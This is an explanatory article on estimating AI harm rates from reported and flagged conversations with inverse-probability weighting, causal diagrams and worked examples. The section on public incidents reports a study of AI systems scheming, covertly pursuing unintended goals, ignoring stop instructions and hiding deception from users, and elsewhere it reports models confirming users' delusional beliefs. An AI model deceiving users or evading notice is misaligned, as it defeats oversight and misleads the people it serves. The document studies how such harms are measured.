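# Estimating harm rates from reported and flagged AI interactions with inverse-probability weighting

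## What reports and flags can say about a harm rate

Inverse-probability weighting estimates a property of a whole population from cases that had unequal chances of being recorded. Each recorded case is weighted by one divided by its chance of being recorded, so a case with a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty. Survey statisticians use the method when some households answer more readily than others, and epidemiologists use it when patients drop out of a study. Companies that run AI systems, and the regulators and researchers who study those systems, have a similar problem. They usually want to know the harm rate, which is the share of all conversations that were harmful, including the ones nobody noticed. But a chatbot may hold millions of conversations in a day, and the ones that people examine for harm are mostly those that a user complained about, a program flagged or an employee passed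 on.

The US Food and Drug Administration runs a public dashboard of adverse events, such as suspected side effects of medicines. Visitors must first acknowledge a notice that its data alone "cannot be used to establish event rates" or to compare products, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. AI developers publish counts with the same limitation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, a page on the enforcement of its rules, lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026, but not the total number of accounts. Some of the bans may have nothing to do with harm, since accounts can also be banned for using the service from an unsupported country. If the number of bans doubled next year, the cause could be more abuse, more users or a better detector.

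### Where the records come from

The simplest reporting channel is a button. In ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down under a message, opens a list of issues and picks "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help pages. The resulting report contains the message and the category the user chose. A thumbs-down without that category records dissatisfaction, which has many causes besides harm, such as a wrong date or a dull poem. In either case, the user has to notice a problem and take the trouble to report it.

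Classifiers flag conversations without any action from the user. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, the model's replies and uploaded files. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once on the same traffic, each built to detect one type of violation. A flag therefore means that a conversation resembled a category someone had built a detector for, and harm of a kind nobody anticipated goes unflagged. The mix of flags also depends on the tools. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. The two tools surely miss different amounts,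 so these counts don't show that known images make up five-sixths of such uploads.

Staff escalation starts from what the other channels have already caught. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it, ban the account or pass the case on. Only a "limited subset" goes to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Escalated files give details such as the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, but they have been selected several times over and so don't represent ordinary traffic.

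Public databases outside the companies also record incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* points out that US aviation has compulsory incident reporting and that intelligent systems had nothing like it, so the collection relies on events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Its founders ask readers to treat it as representative of "public incidents" only. Each entry names the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system involved. The database's editorial guide counts a second article about the same event as another report, not a new incident. This prevents double counting, but the unit is now an event in the world, and nobody knows how many uses passed without one.

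### What the rate is a rate of

Before asking whether a record is representative, researchers have to decide how to define harm, what to count and what to divide by. Published figures differ on all three, sometimes within one document.

The estimated harm rate depends on how harm is defined, even when the data are the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They found severe "reality distortion potential", where the AI confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. They think this second figure is probably a lower bound, since someone who acts on bad guidance and regrets it may never return to say so. Disagreement between human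 raters adds further noise. When clinicians rated model replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

The same document shows how much a rate depends on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The two problems are therefore equally common by user, but the suicidal indicators are considerably more common by message, where the definition also includes implicit ones. These figures measure signs in what users write, not harms done by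 the model, but a harm rate would depend on the unit in the same way.

A user-level rate tends to be higher than a conversation-level rate because a user can have many conversations. If 0.6% of conversations were harmful, independently of one another, someone with ten conversations a week would have a 5.8% chance of at least one harmful one that week. If harm were instead concentrated in a small group of heavy users, far fewer people would be affected at the same conversation-level rate. Converting a rate between units therefore requires knowing how harm clusters.

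Developers have used other denominators. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives rates per 100,000 assistant turns, a turn being one reply from the model. For GPT-5.4 in live use, the rate was 63.4 for harassment and 3.7 for self-harm content. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company counts views of content on Facebook and Instagram instead of posts because a violating post may be seen a million times or not at all. Its estimate is the number of views that showed violating content divided by all views, both taken from samples. The denominator leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so the published rate doesn't cover them.

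For years Facebook published a "proactive rate", the share of the hate speech it removed that its own systems had found before any user reported it. By 2021 the rate was above 97%. Facebook (2021) itself warned that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Hate speech that nobody found is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so a company could reach 97% while missing most of the hate speech on its platform.

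### Who gets into the record

The unit of analysis is an interaction, meaning one conversation or one agent task. Y is 1 if the interaction meets the stated definition of harm, whether or not anyone noticed, and 0 otherwise. X is the exposure, the feature whose link with harm is in question, such as a model version or a product setting. Z stands for covariates, the other recorded facts about the interaction, such as its topic, language or length. R is 1 if the interaction reached the analyst through a report, flag or escalation, and 0 otherwise.

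The harm rate is P(Y=1). What a pile of reports supplies is P(Y=1 | R=1), the share of harm among observed interactions. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(Y=1 | R=1) = P(Y=1) × P(R=1 | Y=1) / P(R=1)

The harm rate among recorded interactions equals the rate among all interactions only if harmful interactions are as likely to be recorded as interactions in general, which is unlikely when the record comes from complaints. The reporting probability, P(R=1 | X, Y, Z), is the chance that an interaction of a given kind is observed. It determines the bias in the recorded rate and can be used to correct it.

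Epidemiologists draw these relationships as causal diagrams, with arrows from each cause to its effect. A confounder is a common cause of the exposure, X, and the outcome, Y. Suppose people in distress are more likely to switch on a companion mode, and also more likely to come to harm whatever settings they use. Distress then has arrows into both X and Y, and the companion mode will look harmful even if it has no effect on harm. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people who are equally distressed.

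A collider is the reverse arrangement, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but if the bell rings and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. If the first coin shows heads, the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. The coins are therefore related among the occasions when the bell rings. Being reported is like the bell ringing if users complain because a reply harmed them, and also because a new feature annoyed them. The diagram is then X → R ← Y, and the feature and harm can be related among reported interactions even if they are unrelated across all interactions.

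Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) classify bias by this contrast in *A structural approach to selection bias*. Confounding comes from common causes, and selection bias comes from restricting the analysis by a common effect (a collider) or adjusting for one. An analyst should therefore adjust for a confounder but not for a collider. With reports, the analysis is already restricted to R = 1, because every case on file was reported.

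Randomization protects against only one of them. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) imagine an investigator who looks up at the sky in front of randomly chosen pedestrians to see whether they look up too, and who then asks everyone for permission to use their data. Shy people tend to refuse, and they seldom look up anyway. People who saw the investigator look up also tend to refuse, because they feel tricked. Those who agree despite the trick are therefore less shy than average and more likely to look up, so the data would show an effect even if there were none. The same bias can arise when a developer turns a feature on for a random half of users and then compares only the complaints.

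How bad all this is for a harm rate depends on one condition. Selection is ignorable if, among interactions with the same recorded covariates, being observed is unrelated to harm:

P(R=1 | X, Y, Z) = P(R=1 | X, Z)

A company that randomly selects 1% of its English conversations and 5% of its French ones for review satisfies this equality, as long as it records each conversation's language. Harm may be more common in one language, but within each language it doesn't affect which conversations are reviewed. If the equality fails, harm changes the chance of being observed even after accounting for the covariates, which is called selection on the outcome. Hernán and Robins note that statisticians use the term "ignorable" for the parallel condition on who receives a treatment, while social scientists use "selection on observables". Writers on missing data call selection on the outcome "missing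 not at random".

User feedback on AI seems to be selected on the outcome, and the direction of the bias varies. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people give feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployed system whose feedback greatly understated its quality, implying 34% against a corrected estimate of 83%.

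Other harms can make users less likely to complain. Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average where the transcript had signs that a user had taken on a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted, or judged someone, in a way that was not their own, and those transcripts often contained expressions of regret. These ratings come from people who chose to rate, so they do not give a reporting probability. Still, they make it unlikely that a thumbs-down channel catches every kind of harm equally well, since people complain about the harm they recognize.

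The same problem occurs on social media. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes Pinterest's monitoring, notes that users do not report content they went looking for. Across the site's policies, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, access to tests limited which infections were detected. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) warned in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that studies of tested people were liable to misstate how common infection was unless testing covered everyone or a random sample.

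### A million conversations

An invented example shows how large the problem can be. A chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations in a month, 200,000 of them with a new feature switched on. Conversations with the feature on are twice as likely to be harmful, but users are much less likely to report the harm, perhaps because the feature makes the replies more agreeable. Staff read every report and always judge correctly whether the conversation was harmful.

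| | Feature on | Feature off | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Harmful conversations | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmless conversations | 198,000 | 796,000 | 994,000 |
| Chance that a harmful conversation is reported | 2% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Chance that a harmless conversation is reported | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Reports that staff confirm as harmful | 40 | 400 | 440 |
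| Reports that turn out harmless | 396 | 1,592 | 1,988 |
| All reports | 436 | 1,992 | 2,428 |

An analyst sees the bottom three rows and, if the company shares its traffic figures, the top one. Everything in between is hidden.

There are two obvious things to do with 440 confirmed harms. Dividing them by all conversations gives 0.044%, about a fourteenth of the true 0.6%, because the calculation treats the 5,560 unreported harms as if they had never happened. Dividing them by the number of reports gives 18.1%, thirty times the truth, because users are far more likely to report a harmful conversation than a harmless one. The lower figure is at least a floor: with correct labels, the real rate cannot be below it. The higher figure is not a ceiling, since in a service whose users mostly complained about trivia, and rarely about harm, the real rate could exceed it. (The same reports also make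 the feature look safer than its absence, a separate problem with its own mechanism.)

Quite different months could have produced the same 2,428 reports, so a closer look at the reports would not settle the harm rate. If users report 10% of harmful conversations whether the feature is on or off, the 40 confirmed harms with the feature on represent 400, and the 400 with it off represent 4,000. The harm rate is then 0.44%, and the feature now appears protective. If instead selection is ignorable given the feature, users report harmful and harmless conversations equally often within each group. The share of harm among the reports is then also the share in the traffic, about 9% with the feature on and 20% with it off, and the overall rate is 17.9%. A rate near 18% may seem absurd for a chatbot, but that judgment relies on knowledge from outside the reports. Collecting another year of reports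 would make the bottom rows of the table more precise but leave the middle rows as uncertain as before.

Weighting recovers the harm rate if selection is ignorable given what is on record. It also works when harm affects reporting, if the reporting probabilities are known from another source. Dividing the 40 by 2% and the 400 by 10%, for example, gives 2,000 and 4,000 harms. An analyst cannot tell from reports alone whether either condition holds.

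## Finding out what decides whether an interaction is observed

Before estimating anything, an analyst has to write down what makes a case more or less likely to enter the dataset by each route. Medical researchers who work from patient records have to do the same, because people who never see a doctor leave no record. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, recommend drawing a causal diagram before selecting or analyzing any data. The diagram's arrows have to come from experts or earlier research, since a program that picks variables by their correlations cannot distinguish a collider from a confounder.

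In their example, medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Students who read 10,000 randomly chosen charts find no link. Others save time by reading only the charts of rheumatology patients, and conclude that gout protects against rheumatoid arthritis. Either disease can send a patient to the rheumatology clinic, so being a patient there is a collider. The students could have foreseen the problem by drawing an arrow from each disease to the clinic, but they could not have discovered it from the clinic's charts, however carefully they read them.

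For AI systems, the question for each channel is whether harm (Y), the exposure (X) or some unrecorded trait (U) has an arrow into R.

### A diagram for each channel

A user report comes at the end of a chain:

X → Y → the user notices and minds → R, with further arrows X → R and U → R

Besides causing harm, the exposure can affect reporting directly. In the invented month, users were less likely to report the same harm when the feature was on. U includes patience, technical skill and an employer's confidentiality rules. A factor that affects only reporting adds little bias, because impatient users who skip the form leave out harmful and harmless conversations alike. The bias is more serious when the factor also affects harm, as when people in distress are both easier to harm and less likely to file a complaint.

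A classifier flag has a different diagram:

X → text of the conversation → score → R, with a further arrow text → Y

The classifier computes a score from the text and flags the conversation if the score passes a threshold. Harm has no direct effect on R, the indicator that a conversation is observed, and the two are related only because both depend on the text. If the developer logs the scores, anyone with the log can compute the exact chance of a flag, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The chance of a user report can't be computed this way because it depends on whether the user noticed the harm and minded it, which nobody logs.

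An exact rule can still leave most harm unobserved. Suppose the classifier flagged 1,000 of the million invented conversations and 600 of those were harmful. The other 5,400 harmful conversations scored below the threshold, so they had no chance of being flagged, and reweighting the flagged conversations cannot account for them. This violates positivity, the requirement that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The developer can fix this by also reviewing a small random share of the conversations below the threshold.

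Developers can at least measure how many relevant conversations a filter loses. Sharma and colleagues used a small, cheap model to screen out conversations with no bearing on their study, such as routine coding, before a larger model classified the rest. When they tested the screen on labeled examples, it wrongly removed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that should have reached the larger model.

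The diagram for staff escalation begins where the other two end:

report or flag → staff review → R, with further arrows Y → R, X → R and U → R

Reviewers pass a case on because they judge it to be harmful or dangerous, so there is an arrow from harm to observation by design. There is also an arrow from the exposure if managers have asked for special attention to a newly launched product. U might be how busy the team was that day, or whether anyone on shift could read the interaction's language.

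Anything that affects whether a conversation is reported or flagged also affects whether it is escalated. Weiskopf and colleagues illustrate this with a gout study that includes only diagnoses confirmed by drawing fluid from a joint. Rheumatologists perform this procedure more often than other doctors, so the requirement reintroduces the bias of selecting patients from a rheumatology clinic, even though the study's criteria don't mention the clinic. Similarly, an analyst who keeps only cases with a completed investigation restricts the data to reported and flagged conversations, perhaps without realizing it.

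The channel can also affect the harm label. Rheumatologists are more likely than other doctors to record a rheumatic disease properly. Similarly, an investigator who reads a user's earlier conversations will find harms that a reviewer with a single transcript would miss, so reviewers may find more harm in escalated files partly because they read them more closely.

Most files mix cases from several channels, so it helps to record which one each case came through. If a harmful conversation has a 2% chance of a user report and a 30% chance of a flag, and the two are independent, its chance of entering the file through at least one channel is 1 − 0.98 × 0.70, or 31.4%. The two may well be dependent, because an angry user is more likely to complain and may also write the kind of message that triggers a classifier.

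### Who gives feedback

Users rarely press the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers, sampling 372 people who had each made more than ten requests. These people rated about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%) and about 2% of conversations. The paper attributes this to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

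The researchers then looked for feedback that users gave without meaning to. They used a language model to classify the mood of each message that followed a reply from the assistant, and it labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. This gives far more data than the buttons do, but it also covers only some interactions. A third of the conversations consisted of a single request, so they had no later message to classify, and a user who gave up in disgust after one bad answer would not be counted. The method also measures only what the user perceived. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

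Typed reactions were therefore mostly negative, as they are in other chat logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labeled the feedback in two collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, and found that negative feedback was frequent in later turns and positive feedback was rare. Button ratings of Claude, however, were mostly positive. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 rated interactions, and 79.8% had a thumbs-up. This difference has several possible causes, since the products and users also differ. One possible cause is that users have more reason to type a correction, which often gets them a better answer, than to type praise, which gets them nothing. A team that read only typed reactions could therefore judge a product much more harshly than a team that read only ratings.

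For harm, it matters more whether approval falls when something goes wrong. In the Claude ratings, approval fell for the kinds of harm that users often regretted, but not for adopted false beliefs or for conversations with only the potential for distortion. Approval of conversations with potential distortion was consistently high across subjects. This pattern fits the diagram for user reports, in which harm affects R only through noticing, because most users who had adopted a false belief expressed continued belief rather than regret.

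Severe reality distortion was so rare in ordinary conversations that a team would struggle to find it in a modest sample. Reading only the conversations rated thumbs-down would make it even harder to find, unless people in distorting conversations are unusually likely to rate them. The ratings do not prove that users prefer distorting replies, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

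### Trends in feedback

The harm rate in feedback can change when the people who give feedback change, even if the rate in the traffic stays the same. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so they used rated ones. They had about 43,000 a month from October 2024 to October 2025 and a smaller number from November. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

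A shift in subject matter explains at most part of the rise. Risky subjects such as relationships and mental health made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs that the user was vulnerable also became more common. The researchers suggest that people may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or that a different set of people may have been giving feedback. They also consider whether people's lives had become harder, but think this unlikely.

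They describe one way the last of these could happen. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so everything else makes up a larger share of the feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month because the code didn't work and 50 that involve a distorted belief. Distorted beliefs then account for 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%. If coding failures halve and nothing else changes, that share nearly doubles to 50 out of 550, or 9.1%.

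Consistent with this account, software development made up a declining share of the ratings, and approval rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Better models would produce both trends, but so would several other changes. The sample can't show which explanation is right, because it contains the same number of ratings for every full month and so doesn't show whether people were rating more or less. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

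The level of a harm rate is even harder to interpret than its trend. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in about 1% of rated interactions in August 2025, compared with 0.048% of ordinary conversations that December. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing rates from the two sources directly, because users choose whether to rate an interaction. Someone who had only the ratings could have overestimated how common these signs were by a factor of about twenty.

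### Incidents that people post in public

Outsiders without access to a company's ratings have to rely on what users publish. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. It also counted related behavior, such as ignoring a direct instruction to stop. The search covered posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

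The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A language model screened them and kept 183,420, and a stronger model scored the evidence in each of those from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more described 698 separate incidents. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

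The number of incidents in the file is the number of interactions, times the share that involve scheming, times the chance that somebody posts convincing evidence. If people used AI agents twice as much and became 2.45 times as likely to post good evidence, the count would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the systems' behavior. The increase therefore doesn't show that AI systems became more likely to scheme. Several new agent tools came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting among the possible causes, and note that estimating how likely the systems are to scheme would require the total number of interactions.

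They also note that professional developers may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality rules, and that less technical users may not recognize what they have seen. People who post need an account, an interest in posting and an incident dramatic enough to be worth the effort. The network's users lean toward technology workers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents are probably over-represented, and uses in healthcare, education and government under-represented. The researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but nobody can determine how much higher without AI developers' internal monitoring data. A few posts may be fakes and some apparent scheming may be ordinary malfunction, which would inflate the estimated rate.

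For scheming, harm can even make a report less likely. The better a system hides what it is doing, the less likely its user is to notice and post about it, and a deception that succeeds completely has no chance of entering the file. The researchers found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer, and they suggest that users may find it hard to notice. Finding no cases of a behavior in this file is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is rare.

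### What selected cases can establish

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, turned these diagrams into a test. They add selection to the diagram as a variable of its own, here R, and ask whether P(Y | X), the harm rate at each level of the exposure, is recoverable. It is recoverable if any two worlds that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data must also have the same P(Y | X). They proved that, from selected data alone, this holds if and only if the diagram makes R independent of Y given X. The rate among the selected cases is then the rate for everyone:

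P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, R=1)

If the independence does not hold, no method can recover the harm rate without further assumptions, however many cases the analyst collects. The proof is to find two situations that have different harm rates but would produce the same data. In the invented month, for example, the feature-on reports are consistent with a harm rate of 1% or of about 9%, depending on how readily users report harm.

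A graph can fail the test even without an arrow from harm to R. Suppose subscribers get a companion mode by default and have a more prominent report button. Other users have to switch the mode on, and most who do are in distress. Among conversations with the mode on, subscribers are then less distressed than other users, and they send more of the reports. The reported conversations will contain too little harm, even though harm has no influence on who reports. Recording who subscribes solves the problem, since the analyst can then compare subscribers with subscribers.

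The odds ratio, the odds of harm with the exposure divided by the odds without it, can sometimes be recovered when the harm rate cannot. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this is possible when selection depends only on the outcome. Suppose users reported 10% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones, whether the feature was on or off. The file would contain reports of 200 harmful and 396 harmless conversations with the feature on, and 400 and 1,592 with it off. The odds ratio is 2.01, the same as in the full traffic, even though a third of the feature-on reports involve harm, compared with 1% of all feature-on conversations. The two odds ratios are no longer guaranteed to match if the feature also changes how readily users report harm.

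Data from outside the selected file can rescue the rate itself. The analyst needs covariates Z that make R independent of Y once both X and Z are known, and needs their distribution in the whole population. The harm rate is then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z, R=1) × P(Z | X), summed over the values of Z

The first factor comes from the selected cases and the second from the traffic logs. Suppose a tenth of the 200,000 feature-on conversations are long, and staff review a random 20% of long conversations and 1% of short ones. They find 220 harmful conversations among the 4,000 long ones and 9 among the 1,800 short ones. The raw rate is 229 out of 5,800, or 3.9%. Weighting the two groups by their share of the traffic gives 5.5% × 0.1 + 0.5% × 0.9, which is the correct 1.0%.

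Knowing the overall harm rate can also help, if the exposure doesn't affect reporting among conversations with the same outcome. In the odds-ratio example, 200 of the 600 reported harms had the feature on, so under this assumption a third of all harms did. If an outside researcher learned that 0.6% of all conversations were harmful and that a fifth of all conversations had the feature on, they could calculate a harm rate of 0.6% × ⅓ ÷ 0.2 = 1.0% for conversations with the feature on.

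Similar results exist for experiments. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) shows how to use the share of severe cases in the population to correct a trial that enrolled 70% of severely ill patients but only 30% of mildly ill ones. A developer could make the same correction to a feature test that enrolled heavy users more often than light ones.

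### Applying the test to each channel

Inverse-probability weighting fails for user reports because harm affects R through whether the user noticed and minded, which an analyst would have to know for every conversation. The closest proxy in the logs is the mood of the user's next message, which a developer could compute for all traffic. But a third of conversations end after one request and so have no next message, and the classifier at Google agreed with human raters only 75% of the time. Weighting fails for public posts for the same reason, and readers of those posts also lack the traffic logs.

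An analyst who knows only the exposure can't recover the harm rate from classifier flags, because the text influences both the flag and the harm. An analyst who also has the classifier's score can, but only for conversations that had some chance of selection, a requirement that Bareinboim and colleagues build into their definition. If the classifier flags conversations above a fixed threshold, the formula gives the harm rate above that threshold and is undefined below it. Adding a random review of low-scoring conversations extends the formula to all traffic. When several classifiers run at once, the analyst needs every score that could have triggered a flag, and outsiders rarely have any of them.

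Staff escalation violates the assumption behind the weighting because reviewers are meant to escalate harmful conversations. If they also record a judgment on every case they dismiss, the company can compute the harm rate among all reviewed conversations. Estimating the rate across all traffic still depends on how conversations came to be reported or flagged for review.

All these verdicts assume that the analyst does not know the reporting probabilities. Knowing them would make a correction possible even where the test fails, but Bareinboim and colleagues think they often can't be known. In their example, people with higher incomes are more willing to disclose what they earn, and a researcher may be unable to find out how much more willing they are.

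## Weighting observed cases to estimate a rate

If an analyst does know each interaction's chance of being observed, getting from the observed cases to a harm rate takes one line of arithmetic. The formula comes from Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), which dealt with samples in which some members of a population were more likely to be picked than others. Write N for the number of all interactions and πᵢ for the probability that interaction i is observed. The estimated harm rate is

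(1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the observed interactions

Harmless interactions have Y = 0 and add nothing, so the sum is a count of the recorded harms, each weighted by 1/πᵢ.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples that chance could have produced equals the true rate. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* proves it in a few lines. The first step is to extend the sum to the whole population by including Rᵢ, which is 0 for every unobserved interaction:

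(1/N) × Σ Rᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over all N interactions

Only Rᵢ depends on chance. It is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its average is πᵢ. Putting that average in its place gives

(1/N) × Σ πᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ

which is the harm rate.

The proof requires every πᵢ to be above zero, but πᵢ can depend on harm. Ignorable selection becomes necessary when the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from recorded covariates, because the estimates can't account for any effect of harm on selection that the covariates don't capture.

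The estimator can give odd results in a single sample. Suppose all of 100 conversations were harmful, and a reviewer read each one with a probability of 10%. The reviewer would read ten on average, and ten harms counted ten times each give the correct rate of 100%. But a reviewer who happened to read 13 would arrive at 130%. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, explain that the total weight of the sample varies by chance while the divisor stays fixed. The usual repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

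Σ (Yᵢ / πᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / πᵢ), with both sums over the observed interactions

Thirteen harms then give 130/130, or 100%. Statisticians call this normalized version the Hájek estimator. It also works when the analyst doesn't know N, or knows only how the probabilities compare. It is slightly biased because chance now affects the denominator too, but Miratrix and colleagues show that the bias shrinks in proportion to the expected sample size and tends to be negligible. Normalizing also usually makes the estimate less variable, according to *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026).

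### A random review that succeeds

Suppose a chatbot service has 100,000 conversations in English and 100,000 in other languages. Its reviewers read a random 10% of the English ones and find 50 that are harmful. Few of the reviewers know other languages, so they read only a random 1% of the rest and find 20 harmful ones. The raw rate of harm among the reviewed conversations is 70 out of 11,000, or 0.64%.

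Each English conversation has a weight of 10, and each of the others has a weight of 100. The weighted count is 50 × 10 + 20 × 100 = 2,500 harms in 200,000 conversations, or 1.25%. This is the true rate if the samples match their groups, with harm in 0.5% of English conversations and 2% of the others. The raw rate is about half as high because ten out of every eleven conversations the reviewers read were in English, where harm is rarer. The weights add up to 200,000, the total number of conversations, so normalizing them does not change the estimate.

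Unequal weights reduce precision. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ = 1/πᵢ

The effective sample size equals the number of cases if all the weights are equal, and falls as a few cases come to dominate the total. Here it is 200,000² / (10,000 × 10² + 1,000 × 100²), or about 3,600. For estimating the overall harm rate, the 11,000 conversations are roughly as informative as 3,600 drawn at random from all traffic.

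Even that is a little optimistic in this example, because the formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for where the harms fall. The 20 harms in other languages make up four-fifths of the weighted count, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate. A 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 1.7%.

*Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) points out that the variance can become very large when some of the probabilities are tiny. One remedy is to cap the weights, which *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists among the methods tried in recommender systems. Capping the weights at 50 in the language example would raise the effective sample size to about 6,400, but it would also lower the normalized estimate from 1.25% to 1.0%, because the conversations in other languages would count for half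 of what they should.

### When the analyst has to estimate the probabilities

The reviewers in that example chose the probabilities themselves, which isn't possible when cases come from user complaints. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for samples whose selection the researcher doesn't control, notes that such samples come without known weights, so the analyst can't apply either version of the estimator directly. The analyst first has to construct weights, typically by fitting a model that uses facts recorded about everyone to predict who is observed.

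Hernán and Robins show how this works with an invented trial of 60 people, half of whom eat wasabi with their meals for a year. Wasabi has no effect, and 17 people die in each group. But many participants drop out, leaving 9 wasabi eaters, of whom 4 die, and 22 others, of whom 11 die. Wasabi seems to reduce the risk of death from 50% to 44% because people with heart disease are more likely to drop out, especially if they have to eat wasabi.

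The researchers recorded heart disease at the start, so they can estimate each person's chance of staying. Of the 20 wasabi eaters with heart disease, 4 stayed, so each counts as five people. Of the 10 without it, 5 stayed, so each counts as two. Among those who stayed, three people with heart disease and one without it died, so the weighted number of deaths is 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17, which is the correct number. The same calculation gives 17 for the other group.

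The correction works because, among people with the same heart condition and the same diet, those who dropped out were exactly as likely to die as those who stayed. This condition is called ignorable selection, and Hernán and Robins stress that researchers cannot test it, since they never learn what happened to the dropouts. If people had left because they felt they were close to death, the weights would have been wrong, and the trial data would not have shown it.

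Positivity requires only that people in every group have some chance of being observed, so it would have failed if all 20 wasabi eaters with heart disease had left. Everyone without heart disease in the no-wasabi group stayed, which isn't a problem because each of them counts once.

Real deployment data tend to have gaps of this kind. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. The table they drew from was itself a sample, taken at a rate that had changed over time, so they weighted the messages to keep them in a fixed ratio to the total number sent. Weighting could correct for the sampling probabilities because OpenAI had set them. But the researchers left out deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, logged-out users, people who said they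 were under 18 and people who had opted out of model training.

These exclusions may not matter much for describing what people use ChatGPT for, which was the study's purpose, but they would matter for estimating a harm rate. If banned accounts held 2% of a service's conversations and half of those were harmful, those conversations would add one percentage point to the rate, and no weighting of the remaining accounts could recover it. A harm rate per message would need a further correction, because sampling one message from each conversation makes a message in a twenty-message conversation one-twentieth as likely to be selected as a message that stands alone.

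The model must include the right covariates and describe their effect on reporting correctly. For instance, an analyst might assume that the chance of a report rises steadily with a conversation's length. If users mostly report very short and very long conversations, the weights will be wrong for both, even though the model includes length. With plenty of data, the analyst can avoid this assumption by computing a separate reporting rate for each range of lengths, but the weights will be noisier for ranges with few reports.

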